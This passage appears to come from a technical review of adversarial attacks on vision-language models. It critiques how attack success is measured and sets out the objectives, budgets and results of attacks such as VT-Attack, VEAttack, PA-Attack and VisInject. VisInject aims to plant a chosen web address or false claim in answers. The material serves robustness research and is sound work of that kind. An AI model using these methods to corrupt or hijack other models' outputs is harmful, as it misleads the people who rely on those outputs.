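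Other judges compare the caption with the image. Zhang and colleagues gave a vision-language model the clean image and the new caption, and asked whether the caption could reasonably describe the image, even if it left things out. They tested four judge models on 100 captions. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of the captions, and all four agreed on 82. The results therefore probably don't depend on which judge was used, but all four could make the same errors, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have checked the judges against people at scale.

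In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) used the model Qwen3.8-27B to judge whether captions were wrong for their images. The model missed the accuracy targets they had set in advance. It marked 11% of the original captions as wrong, against a limit of 5%, and its precision was 87%, against a target of 90%. That precision was measured against labels settled by a language model. Weng and colleagues based their main claim on the judgments of two human annotators instead. Some of the human judgments are doubtful too, since both annotators rejected 3 of 50 original captions.

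False alarms matter most for weak attacks. Suppose a judge rejects 11% of correct captions and catches 90% of wrong ones (the second figure is invented). If a share $p$ of the captions is really wrong, the judge reports a rate of

$$0.9\,p + 0.11\,(1 - p).$$

A reported rate of 20% then means that about 11% of the captions are wrong, and a reported rate of 80% means that about 87% are.

### Accuracy on questions

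For visual questions with ten human answers each, the usual measure is VQA accuracy. If $m$ of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, the model scores

$$\min\left(\frac{m}{3},\, 1\right).$$

Short answers are easier to check than captions, but exact matching still penalises synonyms. Li, Yang and colleagues show an image of a vase of flowers where the reference answer to "How many flowers are in this vase?" is "Lot". A model that answers "Many" is right, but it gets credit only if some of the ten people also wrote "many". Two models couldn't give short answers, so Li, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count matches in meaning instead, which made the test more lenient for those models than for the others.

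Guessing also complicates comparisons between question types. Across the models, MABA lowered accuracy on yes/no questions from 82.74% to 68.73%, and on questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number from 67.07% to 37.60%. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions are the most robust, perhaps because reversing the meaning of a prominent object is hard. But a model without access to the image could still get about half of the yes/no questions right by guessing. Measured from a floor of 50%, the attack removed 43% of the accuracy on yes/no questions, almost the same as the 44% it removed on the other questions. The apparent robustness may therefore come mostly from correct guesses. This comparison is approximate, because a model can sometimes guess the answers to open questions too.

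### Retrieval failure

Retrieval tests the match between image and text without generating any text. A CLIP-type model ranks many captions by their similarity to an image, and an attack succeeds if the correct caption ranked first before the attack but not after it. Li, Yang and colleagues used this definition, which has the advantage of excluding images the model already got wrong.

Losing first place can mean very little, though, because the caption that takes over may belong to a nearly identical scene or even describe the attacked picture correctly. Such near-matches are common. When Weng and colleagues gave every image in a standard dataset the caption of a similar image, both annotators called only 61% of the new captions wrong. A switch between two skiing captions would count as the same retrieval failure as a switch from skiing to giraffes.

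Counting a match anywhere in the top ten captions is a looser test than counting only the first. Weng and colleagues tested 22 models on the pairs that both annotators had rejected. The typical model ranked the wrong caption first for 2.5% of them and in the top ten for 29.6%. An attack study that reports both top-one and top-ten results can therefore distinguish a loss of fine detail from a loss of the whole scene. Neither result shows what a vision-language model would have written about the image.

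### How the measures disagree

An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose a photograph's only reference caption is "two brown horses eat grass in a green field", and the model wrote exactly this for the clean image. After an attack, the model might write the false caption "two brown horses eat grass in a green field beside a giraffe" or the true caption "a pair of chestnut horses grazing in a meadow".

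| Measure | False caption with the giraffe | True paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Words found in the reference | 9 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| Four-word sequences found in the reference | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| GPTScore under the published weights | About 0.9 to 1, so SD@1 | About 1, so SD@1 |
| Similarity to the clean reply, by characters | 0.83 | About 0.5 |
| Comparison with the facts, by a person | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |

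Word overlap gives the false caption a much higher score than the other. GPTScore gives the two nearly the same score, since the judge may accept the giraffe as an extra object. A rule that counts a reply as disturbed when its similarity to the clean reply is below 0.85 would flag both captions. Only the comparison with the facts classifies both correctly.

Suppose the question is what colour the horses are, and seven of ten people answered "brown", two "chestnut" and one "tan". If the model's answer changes from "brown" to "chestnut", its VQA accuracy falls from 1 to 2/3. The score counts a harmless synonym as damage, and the giraffe has no effect on it.

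### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that count as successes, so any flaw in the test for success also affects the rate. Wang and colleagues judged replies by hand and counted a success whenever the description did not fit the facts. They also ran a control with random noise. The results for the model Otter are below, where "end-to-end" refers to Schlarmann and Hein's attack on the output probabilities.

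| Perturbation | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| End-to-end attack | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

Random noise counts as a successful attack about 11% of the time on average, presumably because Otter makes mistakes anyway. On general questions, such as whether there is a pen in the image, the end-to-end attack is only 2.3 percentage points above that level. Its 81.2% success rate on captions would be a very misleading guide to its effect on other tasks.

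Zhang and colleagues count an attack on a question as successful if it turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. By that definition, clean images must have a success rate of zero, but they report an average of 41.4%, so the figures evidently include questions that the models got wrong without any attack. Their attack, GDA, concentrates the perturbation on the image regions that a caption refers to. It reaches 64.5%, so the increase due to the attack is about 23 percentage points.

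Even this difference doesn't give the share of correct answers that the attack destroyed. If a share $c$ of the answers is wrong before the attack and a share $a$ afterwards, at least

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

of the originally correct answers have become wrong. For BLIP-2 the error rate rose from 88.8% to 93.6%, which looks negligible. But BLIP-2 had answered only 11.2% of the questions correctly to begin with, and GDA spoiled at least 43% of those.

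*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a related argument about comparing success rates in red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. It recommends defining precisely what is to be measured before measuring it, and applying a statistical correction when a judge's errors differ significantly between the things being compared. This matters just as much here, because a judge might, for instance, reject one model's wordy captions more readily than another model's short ones.

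### Disruption without control

A single success rate can also hide whether an attack only disrupted the model's answer or replaced it with one the attacker chose. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two outcomes separately on the same replies. In its attack, the attacker tries to make a chosen phrase, such as a web address or a false claim about an election, appear in the answer to a harmless question. The attacker first optimises an image to push several surrogate models towards producing the phrase. A pretrained network then converts that image into faint noise, which the attacker adds to an ordinary picture within a budget of 16/255.

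Liu and Lao used seven phrases, seven pictures and 15 questions. They tested four small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and BLIP-2, in groups of two, three and four that served as both surrogates and victims. This gives

$$7 \times 7 \times 15 \times (2 + 3 + 4) = 6{,}615$$

pairs of replies, one to the clean picture and one to the attacked picture. A program compared the wording of the two replies, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged how much the answer had changed and whether any of the attacker's content had appeared.

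| Outcome | Share of the 6,615 pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording disturbed (similarity below 0.85) | 66.4% |
| Answer substantially or completely changed, according to the judge | 46.6% |
| Any sign of the attacker's content | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The phrase or a close variant in meaning | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The phrase itself, verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

BLIP-2 accounts for a third of the pairs and its replies never changed, so the pooled figures understate the effect on the other three models. For those three, the program classified 99.5% of the replies as disturbed, the judge rated 70.0% as substantially changed, and 1.1% showed any sign of the attacker's content. Liu and Lao describe disruption as roughly 90 times as common as control. That ratio fits the program's pooled figure of 66.4%, but the judge's pooled figure of 46.6% gives a ratio of about 62.

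Disruption stayed between 66.2% and 66.5% whichever phrase the attacker used, but signs of the attacker's content ranged from none to 1.59%. Most disrupted replies contained nothing the attacker had asked for. In the clearest success, Qwen2.5-VL described a screenshot of computer code as a set of browser tabs and included the attacker's web address. In a partial success, DeepSeek-VL described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number, although the attacker had asked for a card number.

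Disruption and control are therefore different outcomes, and a high rate of one is not evidence of the other. But control isn't necessarily rare. Liu and Lao suspect that the pretrained network strips out the details of the phrase, which would be a weakness of this particular attack. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack usually produced its exact target text on a much smaller budget when given enough iterations.

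The disruption figures should also be read with caution because both measure change from the model's own earlier reply, not error. The program is especially easy to trigger. It flagged every reply from Qwen2-VL-2B, while the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2% of them. The comparison covers only clean and attacked pictures. Adding pictures with random noise would have shown how much of the change in wording was harmless.

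Liu and Lao say that they calibrated the judge against "a human labeller", but the labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. It was 0.64 for the degree of disruption, in a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and 0.77 for the attacker's content. The second figure comes from 110 pairs, ten of which Liu and Lao added because they were known examples of the attacker's content. Without them, a sample of 100 would have contained about one positive case. The two models agree reasonably well, but how well either agrees with people is unknown.

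### What a fair comparison needs

The attacks were not all tested with the same perturbation budget. Liu and Lao allowed 16/255, as did Li, Yang and colleagues, which is twice the 8/255 that Wang and colleagues allowed. GDA's budget is also given as 8/255, but that is an average over the image. Under its default settings, a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by up to about 21/255. When Zhang and colleagues gave every pixel the same budget, GDA's lead over VT-Attack shrank from 9.4 points to 2.8 on LLaVA, and from 7.6 points to zero on Qwen2.5-VL.

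A study should report the model's score on clean images and on images with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation. Success rates should count only images that the model got right before the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, random noise lowered the CLIP score only from 31.94 to 31.65, while VT-Attack lowered it to 20.33, so the larger drop is clearly an effect of the attack.

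The measured damage depends on the surrogate model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the surrogate CLIP ViT-L/14 with DINOv2, VT-Attack's success rate against LLaVA fell from 46.0% to 19.2%. Other settings can matter as much. Wang and colleagues report that VT-Attack cut LLaVA's CLIP score by 36%, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a cut of less than 4% with the same nominal budget. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on ImageNet pictures, while Zhang and colleagues ran 100 steps on Flickr30k pictures, and they may also have used different versions of LLaVA or its encoder. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which of these differences was responsible.

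Li, Yang and colleagues report that MABA lowers meaning scores for captions by 58.37% and accuracy on questions by 31.63%. These are relative drops, averaged over the models. The average losses on the original scales are about 44 and 23 points. The same loss in points is a larger relative drop for a model with a lower clean score. For example, losing 20 points is a 25% drop from a clean score of 80 but a 50% drop from 40.

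According to Liu and Lao, the benchmarks HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MM-SafetyBench each give an attack a single yes-or-no score for harmful or target content. Such a test would not detect a wrong but harmless description. Liu and Lao have published all 6,615 pairs of replies with the judge's responses, so other researchers can score the same replies using a different judge or human raters.

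## Attacks on the visual tokens

An attacker can compute a perturbation from the model's final text or from the visual tokens that the text depends on. Schlarmann and Hein used the final text in 2023. Many later attackers used only the vision encoder, which takes less computation and means that one altered image can spoil the replies to many questions.

### End-to-end attacks

Schlarmann and Hein's end-to-end attack carries the gradient of the caption loss back through the whole model to the pixels at every step. With 500 steps and a budget of 1/255, it cut OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, from 84.01 to 9.59. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 34.72% to 1.92%. At 4/255 the caption score was 1.69, lower than the score of about 3 for shuffled human captions, and the model captioned a group of giraffes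 with "spider web" repeated many times. Showing the model four clean example images first hardly helped.

The attack takes a lot of compute because OpenFlamingo has 9 billion parameters and every step requires a forward and a backward pass through all of them. Compute limited Schlarmann and Hein to 500 steps in their main tests. They also needed a correct text for every image, and a different one for every task.

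The perturbation also depends on the prompt, because its gradient comes from the probability of one text after one prompt. The loss therefore doesn't reward damage to details that this text leaves out. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *VEAttack*. An end-to-end attack computed on captions lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 13.1, but lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general visual questions, only from 74.5% to 45.9%. An attack computed on the questions lowered accuracy to 25.3%, but left the caption score at 58.5. Some of the damage thus carried over between tasks on LLaVA, but almost none did on Otter, where the end-to-end attack spoiled most captions but lowered accuracy on general questions barely more than random noise did.

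### Why damage to the encoder reaches every answer

In the chain $v = I(x)$, $p = M(v)$, $z = F(p, q)$, the question $q$ enters only at the last step, so the visual tokens $v$ are the same whatever the user asks. An attacker can therefore corrupt them without knowing the question or a correct answer, and the language model then answers every question from the same corrupted tokens.

The connector could in principle filter the damage out. Mei and colleagues proved that a linear connector can't do so if its matrix $W$ has no zero singular value, which means that $W$ never shrinks a change in the tokens to nothing. If $\Delta v$ is the change in the visual tokens and $\Delta p$ the resulting change in the language model's input, then

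$$\|\Delta p\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta v\|,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They measured about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 10 in the tokens would leave a change of at least 6 in the language model's input. LLaVA-1.5's connector actually has two layers with a nonlinear function between them, so a bound for a single matrix doesn't strictly cover it. The bound also concerns only the size of the change. Whether the answer becomes wrong is a matter for experiments.

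### VT-Attack's three losses

Wang and colleagues published the best-known attack of this kind, VT-Attack, in 2024. It uses PGD to maximize the sum of three losses.

The feature loss moves each token away from its clean value. With $v_i$ as the clean token for patch $i$, $v'_i$ as the perturbed one and $n$ as the number of patches, it is

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D(v'_i, v_i).$$

$D$ is either the squared distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The language model learns about the image only through these tokens, so an attacker has to move them far from their clean values.

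The relation loss addresses a weakness in the first. Attention in the encoder mixes information between related patches, so the tokens for a dog, for example, tend to lie close together. A token may move a long way and still remain in its group. Suppose it starts one unit to the right of the group's centre and moves two units to the left. It is now far from its clean value, but exactly as close to the centre as before. Wang and colleagues therefore sort the clean tokens into clusters with K-means, a standard method that places each point with the nearest cluster centre, and push every token away from the centre $c_{k(i)}$ of its original cluster:

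$$L_{\text{relation}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D(v'_i, c_{k(i)}).$$

They choose the number of clusters separately for each image, by how cleanly the clusters separate.

When $D$ is the squared distance, a little algebra shows how closely the two losses are related:

$$\|v'_i - v_i\|^2 + \|v'_i - c_{k(i)}\|^2 = 2\left\|v'_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_i + c_{k(i)})\right\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Adding them amounts to pushing each token away from the midpoint between its clean value and its cluster centre. The relation loss also doesn't measure relations between the perturbed tokens. It would rise if a whole cluster moved in the same direction by the same amount, even though the tokens' relative positions had not changed.

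The semantics loss acts on the summary vector of the whole image. With $f'$ as that vector for the perturbed image and $g$ as the text encoder's vector for the caption, it is

$$L_{\text{semantics}} = \frac{1}{1 + \cos(f', g)}.$$

The loss rises as the image and its caption become less similar, from about 0.77 at a cosine of 0.3 to 1 at a cosine of zero. Wang and colleagues chose this form to keep the loss on a scale similar to that of the other two. They expected damage to overall meaning and to local detail to reinforce each other. They found that the first two losses worked less well on complex images, whereas the semantics loss was unaffected by complexity, perhaps because a short caption can describe even a crowded scene.

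### What VT-Attack achieved in 2024

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 8/255. They tested each loss separately and in combination. The table gives LLaVA's CLIP score, where lower means more damage, and the success rates on Otter.

| Perturbation | LLaVA: CLIP score | Otter: captions | Otter: general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.94 | – | – |
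| Random noise | 31.65 | 8.9% | 11.4% |
| End-to-end attack | 24.87 | 81.2% | 13.7% |
| Semantics loss alone | 22.81 | 86.0% | 31.5% |
| Feature loss alone | 20.83 | 88.4% | 69.8% |
| Relation loss alone | 20.58 | 89.2% | 71.1% |
| Feature and relation losses | 20.55 | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| VT-Attack (all three) | 20.33 | 91.4% | 71.5% |

Most of the gain on general questions comes from attacking the patch tokens. Using the feature loss alone, the attack succeeds on 69.8% of general questions, and adding the other two losses raises this by less than two points. The feature and relation losses perform almost identically, as expected from the algebra above. The semantics loss helps a little with captions but slightly lowers success on general questions, though the 0.8-point difference may be noise. The CLIP score also fell slightly further without the semantics loss on OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP.

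The captions show a similar difference between the attacks. LLaVA described a clean picture as a dog lying on the ground. After the end-to-end attack it described a small puppy sitting on a fence, and after VT-Attack a person holding a cellphone. The end-to-end attack's caption is wrong about the scene but right about the animal, so the model could probably still have answered a question about the animal correctly. Models that share an encoder gave similar captions for the clean picture but unrelated ones for the attacked picture. This fits the idea that the damaged tokens carry little usable information and each language model fills in the missing content differently.

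All eight victim models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations on each victim's own encoder, and VT-Attack transfers poorly to models with unrelated encoders.

### Perplexity and certainty

Wang and colleagues also asked whether an attacked model is less sure of its answers. They measured perplexity, which for an answer of $m$ tokens is

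$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(z_l \mid z_{<l},\, x + \delta,\, q)\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token of its own answer a probability of 100%. VT-Attack raised LLaVA's perplexity from 1.716 on clean images to 4.505, which means the typical probability per token fell from about 58% to 22%. The model spread its probability over more possible wordings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacked outputs are uncertain.

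That is true of the wording, but perplexity doesn't show whether the model has detected a problem with the image or would express any doubt. Perplexity is high when a model splits its probability between "dog" and "puppy", even if both words are correct, and low when it assigns high probability to each word in a description of a nonexistent cellphone.

For BLIP-2, higher perplexity did not mean more damage. The semantics loss alone gave the highest perplexity, 3.261, against 3.013 for the full attack, but it was the weakest variant by CLIP score. No single perplexity threshold would detect attacks across models, since BLIP-2's perplexity on clean images, 2.443, is higher than mPLUG-Owl2's under the feature loss, 2.362. Within one model, a rise might still be a warning sign of an attack, but judging that would require the spread of values over individual images, and Wang and colleagues give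 only averages.

### VEAttack: one loss instead of three

In 2025, Mei and colleagues removed the caption, the clusters and the summary vector. Their attack, VEAttack, only lowers the cosine similarity between each perturbed patch token and its clean value. In other words, it maximises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(v'_i, v_i).$$

The first of their two reasons for these choices is that LLaVA's language model reads the patch tokens and not the summary vector. An attack on the summary vector changes the patch tokens only indirectly. Mei and colleagues estimate that, with $n$ patches, this change is at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the change in the summary vector, or 0.19 times for 256 patches. Their derivation treats a single layer of attention in which every token attends almost equally to every other, and assumes that the layer's value matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at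 most about 1. They measured a factor of 1.23, which raises the bound to about 0.25 in their formula. The estimate is rough, but attacking the patch tokens directly did lower the caption score more in their experiment. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 when they attacked only the summary vector, to 7.1 when they attacked only the patch tokens, and to 10.5 when they attacked both.

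The second reason is the distance measure. An attacker can raise the squared distance by changing a few components of a token a great deal, or by making the token longer. Doubling a token's length leaves its direction, and therefore its cosine similarity, unchanged. With the squared distance, the caption score fell only to 39.6. On VQAv2 at 4/255, Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered accuracy to 33.2% and cosine similarity only to 38.4%, although Mei and colleagues report that cosine similarity was the best measure throughout.

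The next table compares the attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The times are for the whole COCO test set on one GPU, and the end-to-end attack times are extrapolated from smaller samples. TextVQA is a set of questions about text in images.

| Attack | COCO caption score | TextVQA accuracy | Hours for COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 37.1% | 1.3 |
| One end-to-end attack | 13.1 | 8.1% | 25.5 |
| Several end-to-end attacks combined | 3.1 | 0.0% | 41.9 |
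| VT-Attack | 12.2 | 10.0% | 65.0 |
| VEAttack, 100 steps at 4/255 | 7.1 | 10.1% | 8.5 |
| VEAttack, 50 steps at 8/255 | 5.5 | 9.4% | 5.3 |

VT-Attack is slow here because it runs for 1,000 steps. Each step takes about as long as a step of VEAttack. The combined end-to-end attack still does the most damage, so an attacker who knows the task and has the whole model benefits from using it. Mei and colleagues also tried adding the language model's hidden states to VEAttack's objective, which nearly quadrupled the running time but hardly helped. At 4/255 the caption score changed from 7.1 to 7.3 on COCO and from 6.3 to 5.4 on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset.

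VEAttack's advantage over VT-Attack depends on the task and the perturbation budget. At 2/255, VEAttack lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score to 10.8, while VT-Attack lowered it only to 50.8. On VQAv2 at 4/255, however, VT-Attack lowered accuracy to 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for VEAttack. The 75.7% loss on visual question answering reported in the VEAttack abstract is for TextVQA, and the average loss on VQAv2 was 45.2%.

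Mei and colleagues also suggest that VEAttack makes models hallucinate more, citing a drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score on the POPE test from 84.5% to 42.8%. POPE asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. On a balanced test, a model that ignored the picture and answered "yes" at random 37% of the time would also score about 43%. The drop therefore shows that the model no longer sees the objects, but it isn't evidence that the model invents new ones.

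### PA-Attack: a direction and a set of weights

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PA-Attack* that losses like VEAttack's have two faults. They don't specify what the tokens should move toward, so the attack tends to concentrate on a few tokens and leave some attributes of the image intact. They also treat all tokens alike, although a model keeps much of its performance when half of them are hidden.

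To supply a destination, they run 3,000 other images through the encoder, sort the results into 20 clusters and average the tokens within each cluster. This gives 20 "prototypes", each a full grid of tokens that corresponds to no real picture. For each image they choose the prototype least similar to it. With $r_i$ as the prototype's token for patch $i$ and $w_i$ as a weight, the attack maximises

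$$\sum_i w_i\big[-\cos(v'_i, v_i) + \lambda \cos(v'_i, r_i)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is set to 1. (The final equation in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the attack if followed literally.) VEAttack's loss is greatest when a token points exactly opposite to its clean direction. PA-Attack's loss is greatest when the token points along $r_i - v_i$, with both vectors scaled to length 1, so it has a definite direction to follow. The attack still counts as untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong output.

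Mei and colleagues give a patch more weight if the encoder's summary token attends to it strongly in a middle layer. Attention shifts as the image changes, so they recompute the weights after 50 steps and then run another 100.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, PA-Attack removed an average of 77.1% of the clean score over five datasets, compared with 65.2% for VEAttack. At 4/255 the figures were 79.0% and 71.2%. Part of PA-Attack's advantage comes from its extra 50 steps. With 150 steps for both, the plain loss removed 77.9% of the score on TextVQA and the full method removed 86.3%. On COCO, where little was left to remove, the figures were 94.8% and 96.5%. Using the average of the 3,000 images did almost as well as choosing the most distant prototype. Mei and colleagues report that PA-Attack takes only slightly longer to run than VEAttack.

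The comparison with VT-Attack is less informative, because it ran for only 150 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Its caption score at 4/255 was 29.5, compared with 12.2 in the VEAttack experiments. Even so, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 more than PA-Attack did, to 28.3% compared with 32.5%.

Scores fell less on newer models. With 300 steps at 8/255, PA-Attack lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 73.3 to 57.0, and VEAttack lowered it to 58.2. On an object-detection test, PA-Attack lowered the same model's score from 35.5 to 9.8. Qwen3-VL may have kept enough of the general scene to answer many questions while losing the detail needed to locate objects. These tests differ from those used on LLaVA, so the figures don't measure how much more robust the newer model is.

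### A plain distance is often enough

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, August 2026) returns to the simplest objective, maximising the mean squared distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered and original images. The attack runs for 50 steps and uses no captions, clusters, prototypes or attention weights. It starts by adding extremely faint noise, because at the clean image the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction.

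With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the reported success rates were 93.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 99.8% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B and FastVLM-7B, and 93.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised none of these rates by more than about four percentage points. Targeted attacks with the same budget succeeded between 2.0% and 41.2% of the time.

Attacking only the encoder saves a lot of time and memory because the encoder is a small part of each model. It has 18% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1.6% in FastVLM-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL, an encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds on one GPU, whereas an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. In the two models tested for memory use, it fell from 44–47% of the GPU's capacity to 13–16%.

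The success rates are harder to interpret. A small language model judged whether the new description differed in meaning from the description of the original image, so a correct description that emphasised something else could count as a success. Zini and colleagues report no test with random noise, which would have shown how often this happens. Their budget is also about three times the larger of the two budgets used in the main VEAttack and PA-Attack tests. The larger budget may explain why the squared distance worked so well for them, although Mei and colleagues had found it much weaker than cosine similarity. The saving in time and memory is well supported, but the study doesn't show that the simpler loss is as effective as the others on a small budget.

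### Damaged tokens inside the language model

Researchers have only recently begun to trace what happens after the damaged tokens enter the language model. In their VEAttack experiments, Mei and colleagues followed the first visual token through LLaVA's layers and used t-SNE to plot its positions in two dimensions. The positions formed distinct clusters that spread out layer by layer for clean images, but scattered widely for attacked images. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the plot shows that the damage persists through the layers but not how large it is.

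They also compared how strongly the output tokens attended to the image in each task. Average attention to the image was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for visual questions, while attention to the user's instruction was 0.35 and 0.47, respectively. This may partly explain why the attacks hurt captions more than question answering, although the difference in attention to the image is small and a model can also answer yes/no questions correctly by chance.

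In experiments on three models, *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in most layers, image regions with more attention between text and image were also more sensitive to perturbation. This supports the idea behind PA-Attack's weights, although those weights come from attention inside the encoder. *Hidden Tail* (2025) found that attention was sparse on a clean image but intense and spread over the whole picture after an attack. That attack aimed to make the model produce extremely long answers, so attacks that aim for a wrong description may not produce the same pattern.

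The most detailed trace comes from *Corrupted but Correct* (October 2026). Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues ran a targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 200 COCO images, a budget of 16/255 and the target phrase "A coconut." They applied the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into a ranking of possible next words, and recorded the rank of "coconut" among the 152,064 vocabulary entries. They called 38 images susceptible, because the encoder stage of the attack had worked and the word appeared in the caption, and 153 resistant, because the encoder stage had not reached its threshold.

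At the connector's output, "coconut" had moved up by 5,724 places for the susceptible images and by 3,619 for a sample of 50 resistant ones. After the last of the language model's 28 layers, it was still 3,754 places higher than for the clean image in the susceptible group, but 1,580 places lower in the resistant group, where the reversal occurred around layers 15 to 18. Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the encoder corrupts all images to a similar degree, and that the language model then amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others.

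The numbers support only part of this. The susceptible images had already moved over 50% further at the connector's output, and their shift then shrank, so "amplifies" is the wrong word. The groups also depend on how well the encoder stage worked, so it is hard to argue that the encoder plays no part in the outcome. One result suggests an error in the measurements. When the caption began with "A", the rank of "coconut" as the next word was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, clean and attacked alike. The image was probably missing from that calculation, because a model whose second word didn't depend on the image could hardly caption images at all. Arokiaraj and colleagues instead call the fixed rank an architectural constant.

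*LatentLens* (2026) shows that the logit lens predicts plausible next words, which need not match what a visual token represents. For a patch showing a couch, its predictions included "potato". In the coconut experiment, "coconut" still ranked around 15,000th at the last layer for the susceptible images, even though it appeared in their captions.

Suppression of "coconut" in resistant images is still plausible, and it would help explain why targeted attacks are hard. It offers less protection against an untargeted attack, which doesn't need the language model to accept any particular false concept. The language model can help when it can answer the question without the image. Mei and colleagues found that PA-Attack tends to fail on such questions. In their example, a model asked about a zebra's colour can answer "black and white" from the word "zebra", however badly the attack has damaged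 the visual tokens.

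## Attacks on the match between image and text

An attacker can corrupt the visual tokens without using any text. An older family of attacks starts from a correct caption and breaks its agreement with the image in the shared embedding space. With $f$ as the image encoder, $g$ as the text encoder and $y$ as the caption, the basic attack looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(y)\big).$$

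VT-Attack's semantics loss is a version of this objective. Researchers developed most attacks in this family on models that match images with captions, so the results are harder to apply to models that generate text.

### Why ranking matters more than distance

CLIP-type models place images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, even when they match, a separation known as the modality gap. Two unrelated photographs can therefore be more similar to each other than either is to its own caption, and a low similarity between an image and a text doesn't mean that they are mismatched. To judge whether a caption fits an image, one has to compare its similarity to the image with that of other captions.

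In a hypothetical example, a photograph's true caption scores 0.30 and a wrong caption scores 0.15. After an attack, they score 0.10 and 0.14, so the wrong caption ranks first even though its score has fallen slightly. If the attack had lowered the wrong caption's score to 0.05, the true caption would still have ranked first, even though its score fell by the same 0.20.

The second outcome is a real risk for the basic attack. Let $c$ be the average of all caption vectors, and write each caption vector as $g(y) = c + u(y)$. For an attacked image vector $f'$ of length 1,

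$$f' \cdot g(y) = f' \cdot c + f' \cdot u(y).$$

The first term is the same for every caption, so an attack that lowers only this term moves the image away from text in general and leaves the ranking of captions unchanged. *HQA-VLAttack* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier black-box attacks for lowering the similarity of the matched pair while ignoring that of mismatched pairs, which tends to fall too. But a general drop helps the attacker when a model searches for the best image for a caption, because only the attacked image loses similarity.

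### Co-Attack: changing both inputs together

Zhang, Yi and Sang introduced Co-Attack in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. They tested it on CLIP, which has two separate encoders, and on ALBEF and TCL, which add a third encoder that fuses the image and text vectors.

They found that changing both inputs usually does more damage than changing one, but that two independently chosen changes can work against each other. Suppose that each change alone moves the fused representation by a distance of 1, and that $\beta$ is the angle between the two movements. The combined movement has length

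$$\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\beta}.$$

If a change to the image and a change to the text each have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their combined length is 1.73. At 120 degrees it is 1, so the second change adds nothing, and at 150 degrees it is 0.52, less than either change alone. Zhang, Yi and Sang measured these angles on ALBEF. The angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when the two changes were made independently, and most were below 90 degrees with Co-Attack.

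Co-Attack first replaces one word of the caption, because text is harder to optimise, and then uses PGD on the image with the new caption $y'$ held fixed. For CLIP, the image step maximises

$$L\big(f(x'), f(x)\big) + \alpha\, L\big(f(x'), g(y')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image, $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ is 3. The first term moves the image away from its clean vector and the second moves it away from the altered caption.

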